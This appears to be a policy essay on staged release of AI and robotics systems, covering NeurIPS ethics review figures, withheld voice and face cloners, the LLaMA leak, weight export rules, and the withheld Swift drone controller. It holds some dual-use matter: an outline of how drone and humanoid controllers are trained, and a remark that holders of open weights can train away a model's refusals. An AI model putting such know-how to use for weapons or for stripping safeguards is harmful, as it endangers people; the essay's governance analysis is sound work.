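- **Audience:** the public, people who apply individually, people or organisations that have passed a safety audit, or a trusted community of research groups.

They offered these as options and did not recommend one for any particular case. OpenAI released GPT-2 to the public in stages and gave a few partners early access. A laboratory could instead publish a detailed paper immediately and give the code only to people who applied for it.

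If 20 laboratories all promise to wait until somebody else publishes, the most optimistic one decides for all of them, which is the unilateralist's curse. A fixed release date avoids that problem, but it may arrive before any defence is ready. Regular reviews are more flexible, and they require the laboratory to keep checking. Since a release can't be undone, it makes sense to start with the narrower option when the risk is unclear.

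Developers can also build some protection into what they release. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest requiring consent from the person a program imitates, watermarking its output, or keeping a central record of altered media. Lyrebird, a voice-cloning company, made users speak particular phrases so that they could not upload a recording of somebody else. None of these measures is secure alone, and users may be able to remove them if the developer releases modifiable code.

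Choosing who gets access to a model takes more work than choosing when to release it. OpenAI had to negotiate extensively with prospective partners, and Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting people once for access to several models. They also warned that each additional partner made a leak more likely. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

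A developer that chooses its own testers can choose friendly ones, or cut off those who report problems. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* therefore proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Such a board could also protect small laboratories from losing out to well-connected ones. The board would have needed authority over OpenAI to make much difference in 2019, because a company could otherwise ignore its decisions whenever a competitor was about to publish.

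## Ethics review and misuse checklists at AI conferences, 2020 to 2026

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the biggest, began requiring authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, covering possible harms to society as well as benefits. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, explained in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* that ordinary reviewers would still judge papers on technical merit alone but could flag ethical concerns. Reviewers with expertise in ethics would then have to approve a flagged paper before the conference would accept it.

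Researchers later analysed hundreds of the 2020 statements and found that some described specific harms while others were vague. Bias, privacy, jobs and the environment were common subjects. In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that encouraged authors to discuss ways of reducing any harm, according to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022).

By 2026 the checklist had sixteen questions, which authors answer with yes, no or not applicable and a short justification. The question headed "Safeguards" concerns the release of data or models that "have a high risk for misuse". Its examples are language models, image generators and data scraped from the web, so a roboticist could easily conclude that the question doesn't apply to robotics. The guidance suggests usage rules, restricted access or safety filters for high-risk releases, and adds that many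 papers don't need these safeguards.

### What the reviewers flagged

The 2020 results come from the organisers' account, quoted in Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on theoretical computer science. For later years, the conference published reports, including NeurIPS (2023) and a fact sheet, NeurIPS (2024).

| Year | Submissions | Flagged for ethics review | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
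| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 reviewed | 4 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 1 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 or 500 | No figure |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | No figure |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | No figure |

In 2020, the ethics reviewers saw a flagged paper only if its technical reviews were strong. From 2021, they were supposed to see every flagged paper, which explains much of the jump from 13 to 265. The two totals for 2022 come from different reports by the conference, and neither report explains the difference.

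Besides the four rejections in 2020, NeurIPS conditionally accepted seven papers. (*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* states that the conference could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds that year, which is hard to reconcile with the organisers' account.) In 2021 it accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes, and all eight were eventually accepted. Its separate datasets track rejected one paper, partly for ethical reasons. In 2022 the ethics chairs recommended rejecting or conditionally accepting four dataset papers, but did not report the outcomes. Ethics reviewers in language research also recommended few rejections. *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), counts 391 flagged papers, of which the ethics committee recommended rejecting four.

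NeurIPS did not want to reject many papers on ethical grounds. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) called the reviews "educational, not prohibitive". By 2024 the ethics reviewers could only advise, and the programme committee made every decision, according to Chen and Lakkaraju (2024). The low number of rejections is therefore consistent with the process's aim, but it is also a reason not to rely on the process to stop a dangerous paper.

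A bigger problem is that reviewers disagreed about which papers to flag. In a 2021 experiment, two separate committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the flags were not purely random. Still, whether a risky paper reached an ethics reviewer depended heavily on who read it first.

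The ethics reviewers did not always agree either. When two of them read the same paper, both saw an ethical issue in about 39% of cases, neither did in about 35%, and they disagreed in the remaining 26%. Some reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were badly presented.

The papers that reviewers missed in 2021 included several on surveillance and on generating faces or voices, which the organisers found only by searching for keywords late in the process. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, describe a similar search the next year, using terms such as "surveillance", "facial recognition" and "biometric data generation", none of which would find a paper on controlling how a robot walks.

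Ethics reviewers may not have known how to assess a robotics paper with potential for misuse. Of the 105 whom NeurIPS recruited in 2021, 92 had expertise in discrimination, bias and fairness. Only 34 had expertise in privacy and security, and the example the organisers gave for that category was consent. In 2023, reviewers also flagged more main-track papers for bias and fairness (122) than for inappropriate applications or impact (76). At FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, reviewers flagged 45 papers in 2025, most often for not mentioning approval by an ethics committee (FAccT, 2025). These checks are worthwhile, but a specialist in fairness may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a controller would help somebody arm a robot.

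The workload has also grown. NeurIPS had 396 ethics reviewers for 502 flagged papers in 2023, and 377 for 958 in 2024. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions to the main track alone that year. It acknowledges that many of the people handling papers were new to the job and that some topics had too few experts, but it doesn't give the number of ethics flags.

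Software might take over some of the checking. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah et al., 2024) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers volunteered 234 papers for a language model to compare with the checklist. Such a tool can detect answers that don't match the paper, but deciding whether the paper is dangerous is a different task.

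### What researchers wanted in 2019

Many researchers liked the idea of review before NeurIPS introduced any. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey emailed to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 524 (17%) completed at least part of it between 16 September and 13 October 2019.

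Fifty-nine percent of respondents agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat) that "machine learning research institutions (including firms, governments, and universities) should practice pre-publication review". The survey described this as a strong norm or policy of holding serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing. Support was higher among respondents who knew more about AI safety and among those who wanted the field to prioritize it more.

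That wording is easy to agree with because it commits nobody to withholding anything and leaves out who would make the final decision. It also places the discussion within the institution that did the research, possibly months before the paper reached a conference. The 59% is therefore weak evidence of support for letting conference reviewers block publication.

Of the same researchers, 84% thought authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. They also distinguished sharply between military uses, with 58% strongly opposing work on lethal autonomous weapons and 6% strongly opposing work on military logistics. A controller that lets a humanoid carry heavy loads could be useful for both weapons and logistics.

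The survey's respondents were somewhat more likely to be academics than those who did not respond, and they answered before OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2. The 59% is therefore not a reliable measure of what researchers think in 2026.

### "Simulation-only"

Three papers from 2026 give examples of what roboticists and researchers in related fields write under "Safeguards", but they are too few to show how common such answers are.

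In *Humanoid Horizon*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to tidy cluttered rooms by carrying large objects, one after another, to their places. With two objects, it succeeded more than 80% of the time at each stage. They answered "Yes" to the safeguards question, on the grounds that their models are "simulation-only and pose limited misuse risk". In an appendix, they acknowledged the dual-use concern that people could repurpose humanoids able to handle objects on their own. They said they would address this by releasing only the simulation framework and the trained policies (the learned programs that choose the robot's movements).

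Somebody else would want exactly those things. Elsewhere in the paper, the team calls its results "a meaningful step toward deployment on physical humanoid platforms".

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, studied how many of its planned movements a robot arm should make before it looks again and replans. Their method raised the success rate on real robots from 50.7% to 70.4%. They released code and trained policies, and answered "N/A" because the release "does not include high-risk models or datasets". Under the previous question, they mentioned the risk of deploying more capable robot policies without proper safety controls. Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, also answered "N/A". They released a simulated rat, a model of the nerve circuits that make it walk, and the simulator and training code.

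The last two answers seem reasonable, since a simulated rat and a program for stacking bowls are of little use to a criminal. *Humanoid Horizon* is probably low-risk too, because its success rate falls as the list of objects gets longer, and moving bedside tables doesn't teach anyone how to hurt people.

But "simulation-only" is a poor reason for that conclusion, because roboticists train controllers in simulation in order to transfer them to real machines. The *FALCON* walking controller was simulation-only until it first ran on a real robot.

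Reviewers need to know how much work remains between the released files and a working robot. *Humanoid Horizon* first trains a "teacher" program, then a "student" that imitates it using only camera images and written instructions. The student does not need the privileged information that a simulator can supply, so it is closer to something a real robot could use. A better answer to the safeguards question would state which of the two programs the team is releasing, whether the simulated body matches a robot that people can buy, and what a stranger would still have to add. Most authors could write that in three sentences, and a reviewer without security training could check it.

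### Preprints and the robotics conferences

NeurIPS lets authors post their papers publicly before it makes any decision about them. Its template, NeurIPS (2024), has a setting for preprints, which authors may distribute as they like if they don't name the conference. In 2024 the deadline for main-track papers was 22 May, and ethics review ran from 16 to 26 July. A paper posted on the day of the deadline would have been public for nearly eight weeks before ethics review began.

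Most of these preprints go to arXiv, a free server for papers in physics, mathematics and computer science. Its volunteer moderators check that a submission fits its subject and looks like genuine scholarship, but they do not peer-review it, and arXiv doesn't ask authors anything like the safeguards question. It can tighten its rules, as it did in October 2025, when its computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them, because it was receiving so many produced with AI. That rule saves moderators' time but doesn't apply to a research paper that presents a new controller.

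The two largest robotics conferences, ICRA and IROS, follow the publishing rules of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Authors who experiment on people or animals must report whether an ethics committee approved the work. This requirement protects research volunteers, such as someone whom a robot lifts out of bed in a laboratory, but not people whom a stranger later attacks with a copy of the same software.

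### Is a late review worth having?

Authors can answer a checklist's misuse questions in a few minutes, and the questions probably lead some of them to think about misuse for the first time. The 2021 organisers reported that some authors improved their papers considerably after an ethics review, although authors replied to only 31% of the reviews.

The best argument for the NeurIPS ethics review process is its influence on other institutions. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up their own ethics reviews to help decide which projects to approve, and cited the NeurIPS process as a reason. Luccioni and colleagues ran the NeurIPS process, so they had an interest in showing its influence. Still, such reviews can change a project before it starts, as the biosafety reviews at Duke University can.

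Outsiders can't easily tell how ethics reviewers treat robotics papers. According to *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Ethics Reviewers* (Hyland and Moss, 2026), NeurIPS keeps the ethics flags confidential, and ethics reviews become public only if an accepted paper's authors choose to release them. There is good reason for this confidentiality, because a public list of worrying papers would help people find research to misuse.

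The timing objection is strong for the paper but weaker for the code. The *Humanoid Horizon* team promised to release its code and data once a conference had accepted the paper, so reviewers could still have asked for changes to the release. In 2021, ethics reviewers sometimes recommended restrictions on distributing code or data, and authors who badly want a paper accepted will usually agree to them. Nie et al. and Bhattasali et al., however, had already put code online.

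If NeurIPS used that power often, it would give authors a reason to post their code before submitting, as secrecy orders once did for inventors. NeurIPS could avoid this by requiring authors to show that someone at their own institution had considered the release before any of it went online, which is close to what the 59% agreed to in 2019.

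## Voice cloners, synthetic faces and model weights held back, 2022 to 2026

Some companies already decide which of their systems to release. In 2023 and 2024, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced four systems that imitate people's voices or faces, but did not release them to the general public because people might misuse them.

The first of these voice cloners was Meta's Voicebox, announced on 16 June 2023. It can read any text aloud in a person's voice, given a two-second recording of them. Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) offered audio samples and a research paper explaining the method, but not the model or its code. The paper also described a program that could distinguish Voicebox's output from real speech.

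Microsoft followed in April 2024 with VASA-1, which animates a single photograph so that the person in it seems to speak a recording. According to *VASA-1* (2024), it produces up to 40 frames per second on one consumer graphics card with a delay of about a sixth of a second, which is fast enough for a video call. On the project's page, *VASA 1*, the researchers ruled out releasing a demo, a product or further technical details until they were "certain that the technology will be used responsibly". Their paper still described the method and reported that a model trained on a tenth of the data, or 50,000 video clips, matched lips to speech about as well as the full one. That result gave anyone trying to copy the system an estimate of how much data to start with.

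Microsoft's VALL-E 2, from June 2024, clones a voice from a few seconds of speech. On two standard collections of recordings, its output scored better than the real recordings for accuracy, naturalness and likeness to the speaker. Microsoft published the method, along with audio samples in *VALL-E Family*, but had no plans to put the model in a product or open it to the public. It worried that people would use the model to fool voice-identification systems or impersonate a particular speaker.

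OpenAI published the least about how its system works. It built Voice Engine, which can clone a voice from a 15-second sample, in late 2022. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) announced that a few partners had been testing the cloning feature since late 2023. By then, OpenAI was already using Voice Engine for the preset voices in ChatGPT. Doctors at one partner recreated the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had made for school.

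### How long the open versions took

*F5-TTS* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes a voice cloner that anyone can download. Most of the team worked at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. According to the project page, the weights went online on 8 October 2024, nearly 16 months after Meta announced Voicebox and about four months after VALL-E 2.

Chen and colleagues started from the published method behind Meta's Voicebox, which learns to fill gaps in recordings from the surrounding sound and a transcript. Researchers at Microsoft had simplified this method in a June 2024 paper, but their version trained slowly and garbled some sentences. Chen's team fixed both problems and trained their model on about 95,000 hours of public recordings. The training took eight graphics processors just over a week, which would cost roughly $3,000 at $2 an hour per processor.

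| System | What the public got | Words wrong | Likeness to the speaker | Real recordings on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voicebox | Paper and samples | 1.9% | 0.662 | 2.2% and 0.754 |
| VALL-E 2 | Paper and samples | 2.44% | 0.643 | 2.2% and 0.754 |
| F5-TTS | Paper, code and weights | 2.42% | 0.66 | 2.23% and 0.69 |

The figures come from Chen and colleagues, who tested F5-TTS on a different selection of recordings from the other two systems. The table therefore shows how real speech scored in each test. The three systems look roughly similar, but the comparison is too loose to rank them.

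Meta therefore gained at most about sixteen months by withholding the files, and probably less, because weaker open cloners such as XTTS came out in 2023. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument about moderately skilled attackers fits this case well, since a skilled university group needed only the paper, while an amateur had to wait for the download. The downloaded model ran on an ordinary gaming card and produced ten seconds of speech in about a second and a half.

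Developers have continued to release models openly. In December 2024, six months after VALL-E 2, *CosyVoice 2* (2024) reported speech on a par with human recordings. The *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026) accompanied the release of the model's weights, code for adapting it and software for running it as a live service. According to the blog of Pinggy, a software company, an open-weight cloner called Breeze TTS 2 overtook the flagship model of ElevenLabs, a leading commercial voice company, in a ranking based on listeners' votes in August 2026. Breeze TTS 2's licence forbids commercial use, but this is unlikely to deter fraudsters.

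Synthetic faces are harder to compare. About two months after VASA-1, researchers at Fudan University released Hallo, an open program that animates a portrait from speech, but Hallo was far too slow for a live call.

### What is known about fraud

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its figures for 2025. It recorded 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Investment scams made up $632 million of those losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Losses from "distress scams", in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, were a little over $5 million according to SecureWorld's *FBI*, or about 0.6% of the AI total.

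The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low. Some victims are too embarrassed to report the crime, and others never learn that the voice was synthetic. Even so, $5 million is small for such a widely discussed crime, and most AI-related losses came from scams that don't depend on imitating a relative's voice.

*AI ‘voice cloning’ scams are on the rise* (Duffy, 2026) describes a Californian who paid thousands of dollars after a call that sounded like her daughter in distress, then rang her daughter and found her at work. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports a similar case in October. Companies can lose more per call. *Deepfake fraud goes industrial* (The News International) reports that a finance officer at a Singaporean multinational paid out $500,000 in 2025 after a video meeting with fake executives.

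None of these accounts identifies the software used, so they can't show whether open weights made the crimes possible. The fraudsters might equally have paid for a hosted service. In 2025 the magazine Consumer Reports tested six commercial voice-cloning products and found that four had no technical check that the speaker had agreed. Other companies were selling the same ability to anyone who ticked a box, which limited what Meta's and Microsoft's caution could achieve.

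### What a company can do while it holds the weights

OpenAI now sells voice cloning to eligible customers, who have to go through its sales team. The speaker first records a set sentence of consent, and the request fails if they depart from the script. The customer then uploads a sample of up to a minute, which the service rejects if it comes from a different speaker. An organisation can have at most 20 cloned voices.

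This is the stronger form of gated access, because customers never receive the model. They send text to OpenAI's computers and get sound back, so OpenAI can turn customers away, monitor how approved ones use the service, and delete a voice or close an account when something goes wrong. The partners who tested Voice Engine also had to tell listeners that the voices were artificial, and OpenAI watermarked the audio so that it could trace a recording to its source.

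Tracing has worked at least once. In January 2024 a robocall imitating President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. The security company Pindrop linked the audio to ElevenLabs' software, and ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible, Bloomberg reported. The calls had already gone out, so the tracing helped investigators more than voters.

Someone might also be able to get past the consent check by using an open voice cloner to fake the recording it relies on. Access restrictions protect people less as more good cloners become available without them.

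A company can shut down a service it hosts. Meta opened a public demo of Audiobox, Voicebox's successor, in December 2023 (Meta, 2023) and had taken it down by February 2026.

Microsoft also tried to hold back a model, but one it had already published. On 25 August 2025 it released VibeVoice, which can generate a 90-minute conversation among four speakers. Eleven days later it removed the speech-generation code, and explained in its *VibeVoice* (2025) that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Volunteers had already copied the code, as the licence allowed. One posted a backup, also called *VibeVoice* (2025), and the day after the removal promised unofficial code for training the model further. Another collection, *vibevoice-models*, preserves the largest version.

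That collection lists Microsoft's safeguards, including a spoken notice that AI generated the audio and a log of users' requests. A scammer can cut the notice from the recording, and Microsoft can't log what happens on somebody else's computer. Deleting the original made VibeVoice a little harder to find, which may have put off a few casual users.

### The LLaMA leak and the value of a few months

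Sending a model's weights to approved users gives a developer much less control than running the model for them as a service. Meta learned this after announcing LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights under a licence that, according to The Stack, allowed only non-commercial research. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies but had no way to find those on private computers. Within another week or so, a programmer had a small version running on a laptop.

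Meta had vetted the applicants who received LLaMA, but one of them, or someone with access to one of their computers, leaked the model. Clear evidence of serious harm from the leak is hard to find, while the benefits to research were obvious almost immediately. Meta withheld Voicebox in June 2023, but in July it published LLaMA's successor for anyone to download.

LLaMA also shows how developers can use hosted models to improve open ones. That March a Stanford group adapted the smallest version into Alpaca, a model that follows instructions, by training it on 52,000 examples written by one of OpenAI's hosted models. Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite Alpaca as a sign that capable models were becoming cheap. OpenAI had kept its weights secret, but anyone who paid could collect its model's answers and train another model to imitate them.

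The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight language models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In December 2026 the leading open models are Chinese and still some months behind. This lag is a reasonable measure of how much time a company gains by withholding a new model's weights, but it is based on tests of general ability. An open model might take more or less time to catch up at a particular dangerous task.

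Delaying a release by a few months is worthwhile if people use the time to prepare. When OpenAI announced Voice Engine, it urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, a change a bank can make fairly quickly once it decides to. It also wanted the public to learn what the technology could do, which has happened more slowly. Henry Ajder, who advises governments and companies on synthetic media, told Duffy that it isn't fair to expect ordinary people to spot a cloned voice, and that he struggles to do so himself. The usual advice in 2026 is to agree on a family code word or call back on another line. Families could have started doing this in 2023, so another few months of secrecy seem unlikely to have made much difference.

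### Two papers where AI met biology

Withholding research is easier to justify where a mistake could kill many people. In March 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that software for finding safe medicines could also propose highly toxic molecules, but they withheld the molecules and some technical details. They also suggested that developers offer such models as a hosted service and share code and data only on request.

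This was one company's private decision, and a researcher who wanted the missing details would have had to ask that company. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues made a more lasting arrangement for a paper in *Science* in October 2025. In a project led by Microsoft, they had found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce sequences that DNA suppliers' safety screening missed. They worked with the suppliers on a fix before publishing, and gave the sensitive data and code to an outside body, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS).

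IBBIS holds the material in tiers based on how much harm it could do. Applicants give their name, affiliation and intended use. Biosecurity experts review each request, and approved applicants sign an agreement on how to use and protect the files. IBBIS can move material to a more open tier if the danger passes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this, and the arrangement allows for a successor if IBBIS has to stop.

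IBBIS holds the details and decides who qualifies for them, two of the jobs that Philip Campbell of *Nature* complained nobody was there to do for the bird flu papers. Keeping the details confidential is still difficult, because an approved laboratory has the files and could let them leak, as one of Meta's approved recipients may have done with LLaMA. But a few screening specialists are easier to supervise than the thousands of researchers who wanted LLaMA, and the tiers let most of those specialists work without the most dangerous files.

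This procedure would suit few voice cloners. The people who need one include patients, film studios and game developers, and they would send more applications than a committee of experts could sensibly read.

### Export rules on weights

For four months in 2025, governments seemed likely to control model weights directly. On 15 January the US Commerce Department published a rule requiring an export licence for the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The rule made exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. It left out openly published weights and closed models weaker than the best open one, because controlling them would achieve nothing.

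Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department said the rule burdened American companies and offended countries it ranked lower.

If the rule had lasted, a company could have avoided licensing by publishing its model's weights, just as cryptographers could by using the exclusion for published information. The rule would also have weakened over time, because each stronger open model would have exempted more closed ones. It made more sense as protection against theft and quiet sales than as a way to keep a capability from spreading.

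The United States does not seem to have issued a replacement aimed specifically at weights. Published weights remain outside the Commerce Department's regulations. A company that sends unpublished weights abroad must still obey embargoes, lists of banned recipients and the rules against helping weapons programmes. European Union law has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It exempts open models from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Makers of models with systemic risk must test for dangers and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

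By the middle of 2026, attention had turned to Chinese models. Revelli writes in *Every connected robot is a dual-use device* that the US Congress had restricted the use of certain Chinese models and that Beijing was considering export controls on the weights of its own. He runs a robot company that promotes itself as an alternative to Chinese suppliers, so he stands to gain from alarm about them. An American restriction on use keeps a model off some American computers but leaves the files online for everyone else. Chinese export controls could stop future releases, and since the best open models are Chinese, they might lengthen the lag more than any US measure so far.

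Revelli's example is Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose makers planned to publish the weights on 27 July. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, and running the model would need a rack of expensive processors. Models of this size are out of reach for most amateurs even without a law. The voice cloner F5-TTS has only 336 million parameters, about one eight-thousandth as many, so its size doesn't keep amateurs from using it.

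### The case for publishing the weights

Unlike a hosted service, a published model lets outsiders look inside it, alter it to see what changes, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. Researchers who relied on the Audiobox demo lost it when Meta closed the page. Secrecy also made the withheld voice cloners hard to judge. Chen and colleagues complain that fair comparison was difficult because earlier teams had tested their systems on different selections of recordings without releasing the lists. Chen's team published its own test set in response.

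People who build forgery detectors need fakes as training data. Microsoft makes and uses its own. *VASA-3D* (2025), which describes a three-dimensional successor to VASA-1, reports that adding the new model's output to the training data made detectors better at recognising other fakes too. A university that had the model's weights could generate as many examples as it liked instead of relying on Microsoft to share some.

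Whittlestone and Ovadya share Righetti and Boulanin's worry that laboratories might use safety as a pretext for keeping advances to themselves, which would leave a few wealthy groups in control. A company that withholds a model for safety also keeps it from competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive counted for more. OpenAI sold preset voices based on Voice Engine while it withheld the cloning feature. There is nothing sinister in that, but it shows that a company can be cautious and still keep its market.

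Access restrictions also exclude people unintentionally. OpenAI's consent sentence is available in 16 languages, none of them African. One partner in the Voice Engine preview had used the tool to coach community health workers in Swahili. A Swahili speaker who wants a cloned voice today must read the consent sentence in another language and needs an eligible company to take an interest. With open weights, a local developer can train the model on Swahili without asking permission, and a patient who is losing her voice can keep the recordings on her own computer.

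In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time. It recommended that the government watch for danger signs and stay ready to act. It assessed marginal risk, meaning the harm that open weights make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools.

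By that test, withholding one more ordinary voice cloner in December 2026 would achieve very little, because scammers already have plenty to choose from, and it would hurt researchers, small companies and patients. It makes more sense to withhold the weights of a model that can do something dangerous that no public model can do, especially in biology, because anyone with the weights can train away its refusals. Its makers can begin with a hosted service and publish the weights later if the danger turns out to be small or somebody builds a defence. Judging by the open-model lag, they would have months to find out, and probably not years.

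## Robot code, simulators and humanoid hardware, 2022 to 2026

A trained robot controller, like a voice cloner, is a set of model weights, but it is far smaller and does nothing until somebody loads it onto a robot. Restrictions could therefore apply at more points: the simulator, the training code, the finished controller and the robot. Which of these is worth restricting depends on how roboticists make a controller and which part of the work is hard.

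### How a humanoid learns to move

The work begins with a computer model of the robot, which lists the size and weight of each limb, how far each joint bends and how strong each motor is. Roboticists load it into a simulator that imitates gravity, friction and collisions. Both are easy to get. Google DeepMind made MuJoCo, one of the most widely used simulators, open source in 2022, and manufacturers often publish models of their robots so that customers can write software for them. A restriction could prevent the release of an unusually accurate model or a simulator built for combat, but the ordinary tools are already on many computers.

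The simulator then runs many copies of the robot at once, often thousands on a single graphics card. Every copy uses the same controller, a small neural network that reads the robot's tilt, speed and joint angles many times a second and sends commands to the motors. At first these commands are close to random and the copies fall over. A limit on computing power, the usual proposal for the largest AI models, would be useless here because Miller and colleagues trained their patient-lifting robot on one consumer graphics card.

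A formula called the reward scores what each copy does. For walking, it typically gives points for matching a requested speed and staying upright, and takes points away for falls, jerky movements and wasted energy. For handling objects, it might add points as the hand nears the object and as the object nears its destination. Papers usually list these terms, but researchers could leave out how many points each one is worth. Those values take patience to get right, because a badly balanced reward can produce a robot that earns points by standing still.

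After each batch of attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward than expected more likely. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization, dates from 2017 and anyone can download it, so restricting this step now would not keep the algorithm from anyone.

A controller trained on one perfect simulated robot tends to fail on a real one, where the floor may be more slippery or the motors weaker. Roboticists therefore train it on many simulated copies of the robot, each with slightly different friction, weights, motor strength and sensor delays, and shove the copies at random moments. A controller that copes with all of this has a fair chance of working on a real robot. The technique is public knowledge, but good settings for a particular robot come from experience, and a laboratory could keep those secret.

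Finally, the roboticists load the network onto the real machine, watch what goes wrong and go back to the simulator. This step requires a robot, which gives the manufacturer some power over who can do it. The manufacturer can refuse outsiders direct control of the motors, or sell that access only to customers it has checked. A ready-made package like *Booster Gym* also saves outsiders a lot of work at this stage.

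### Swift, a drone whose code stayed private

The clearest case of a robotics team withholding code for fear of misuse involves a racing drone, which learned in much the same way as human-like machines do. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes the drone, Swift, which flew a 75-metre course of seven gates using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, and its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human one.

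The team published pseudocode, an outline of the program that people can read but computers cannot run. In a two-sentence statement on code, it said it was keeping the full source code private "to safeguard against potential misuse", but did not specify what misuse. Explosive drones are the obvious worry. A drone that steers by its own camera needs no radio link to a pilot, so an army can't stop it by jamming the signal.

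The rest of the method is public in great detail, including the reward:

reward = progress + view + smoothness − crash

*Progress* is how much closer the drone has come to the next gate since the last step. *View* rewards pointing the camera at that gate, which helps the drone work out where it is. *Smoothness* discourages violent commands, and *crash* subtracts five points if the drone hits a gate or leaves the flying area. Training ran 100 simulated drones in parallel for a total of 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation with a gaming graphics card. The dimensions in the paper imply that Swift's controller has about 21,000 learned numbers, few enough to fit in an email.

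Getting the controller to work on a real drone was harder. Kaufmann and colleagues flew a first version for about 50 seconds while external cameras recorded the drone's true position, then compared the recording with the simulator's predictions and the estimates from the drone's own sensors. They built the differences into the simulator, rather than varying the simulated drone's physics, and trained the controller further. In simulated tests with realistic errors, none of the rival methods completed a lap, including one that relied on varied physics.

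So the valuable part was a short set of careful measurements. Anyone with the full code would still have needed new measurements for a different drone or course, because the errors depend on both. Swift was also designed for a course that looked as it had in training, and it was not trained to recover from a crash. A weapon would have to fly through unfamiliar places and find a moving target.

Swift's learned controller ran on top of Betaflight, the same open-source flight program that Ukrainian manufacturers put in kamikaze drones. The drone's airframe followed an open-hardware design. The team withheld the controller, but anyone could download the flight program and the airframe design.

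### How far the copies got

In April 2026 a developer reported in a programmers' forum thread, *Simulating a 2D Quadcopter from Scratch* (daww, 2026), that they had spent six months replicating the Swift paper. The developer's account does not show that withholding the code delays a competent person by six months.

*2d quadcopter simulation* (mrandri19, 2026), the blog post that started the thread, derives the equations for a drone that can move only up, down and sideways, and simulates it in a short Python program. *Simulating a 3D Quadcopter from Scratch*, by the same person under the name daww, extends the simulation to three dimensions. Neither post shows a trained racing controller or a flight by a real drone. In later replies in the thread, daww described the learned controller as future work and had not yet thought much about aerodynamic effects beyond drag. The developer may have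 got further in private, since the posts were meant to explain things learned along the way. The developer has spent six months so far, and nobody has shown that this was enough.

In *Reinforcement-Learning-Based Drone Racing for Nanocopters Using a Self-Developed Motion-Capture-System*, Zemp, a Swiss school student, describes writing a simulator, training a controller in it and flying a tiny real drone at up to 25 km/h through gates with openings about the size of a sheet of A3 paper. The work of Swift's group in Zurich inspired the project. But four cameras around the room supplied the drone's position, which removes the hardest part of Swift's problem, and drones in professional races exceed 100 km/h.

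Other researchers published their own code. *Learning Generalizable Policy for Obstacle-Aware Autonomous Drone Racing* came out in November 2024, about fifteen months after Swift, with a public training program. Its simulated drones flew at up to 70 km/h through cluttered courses they had not encountered in training. Someone building a weapon might value the ability to handle an unfamiliar course more than the ability to beat a champion on a familiar one, although these results came from simulation.

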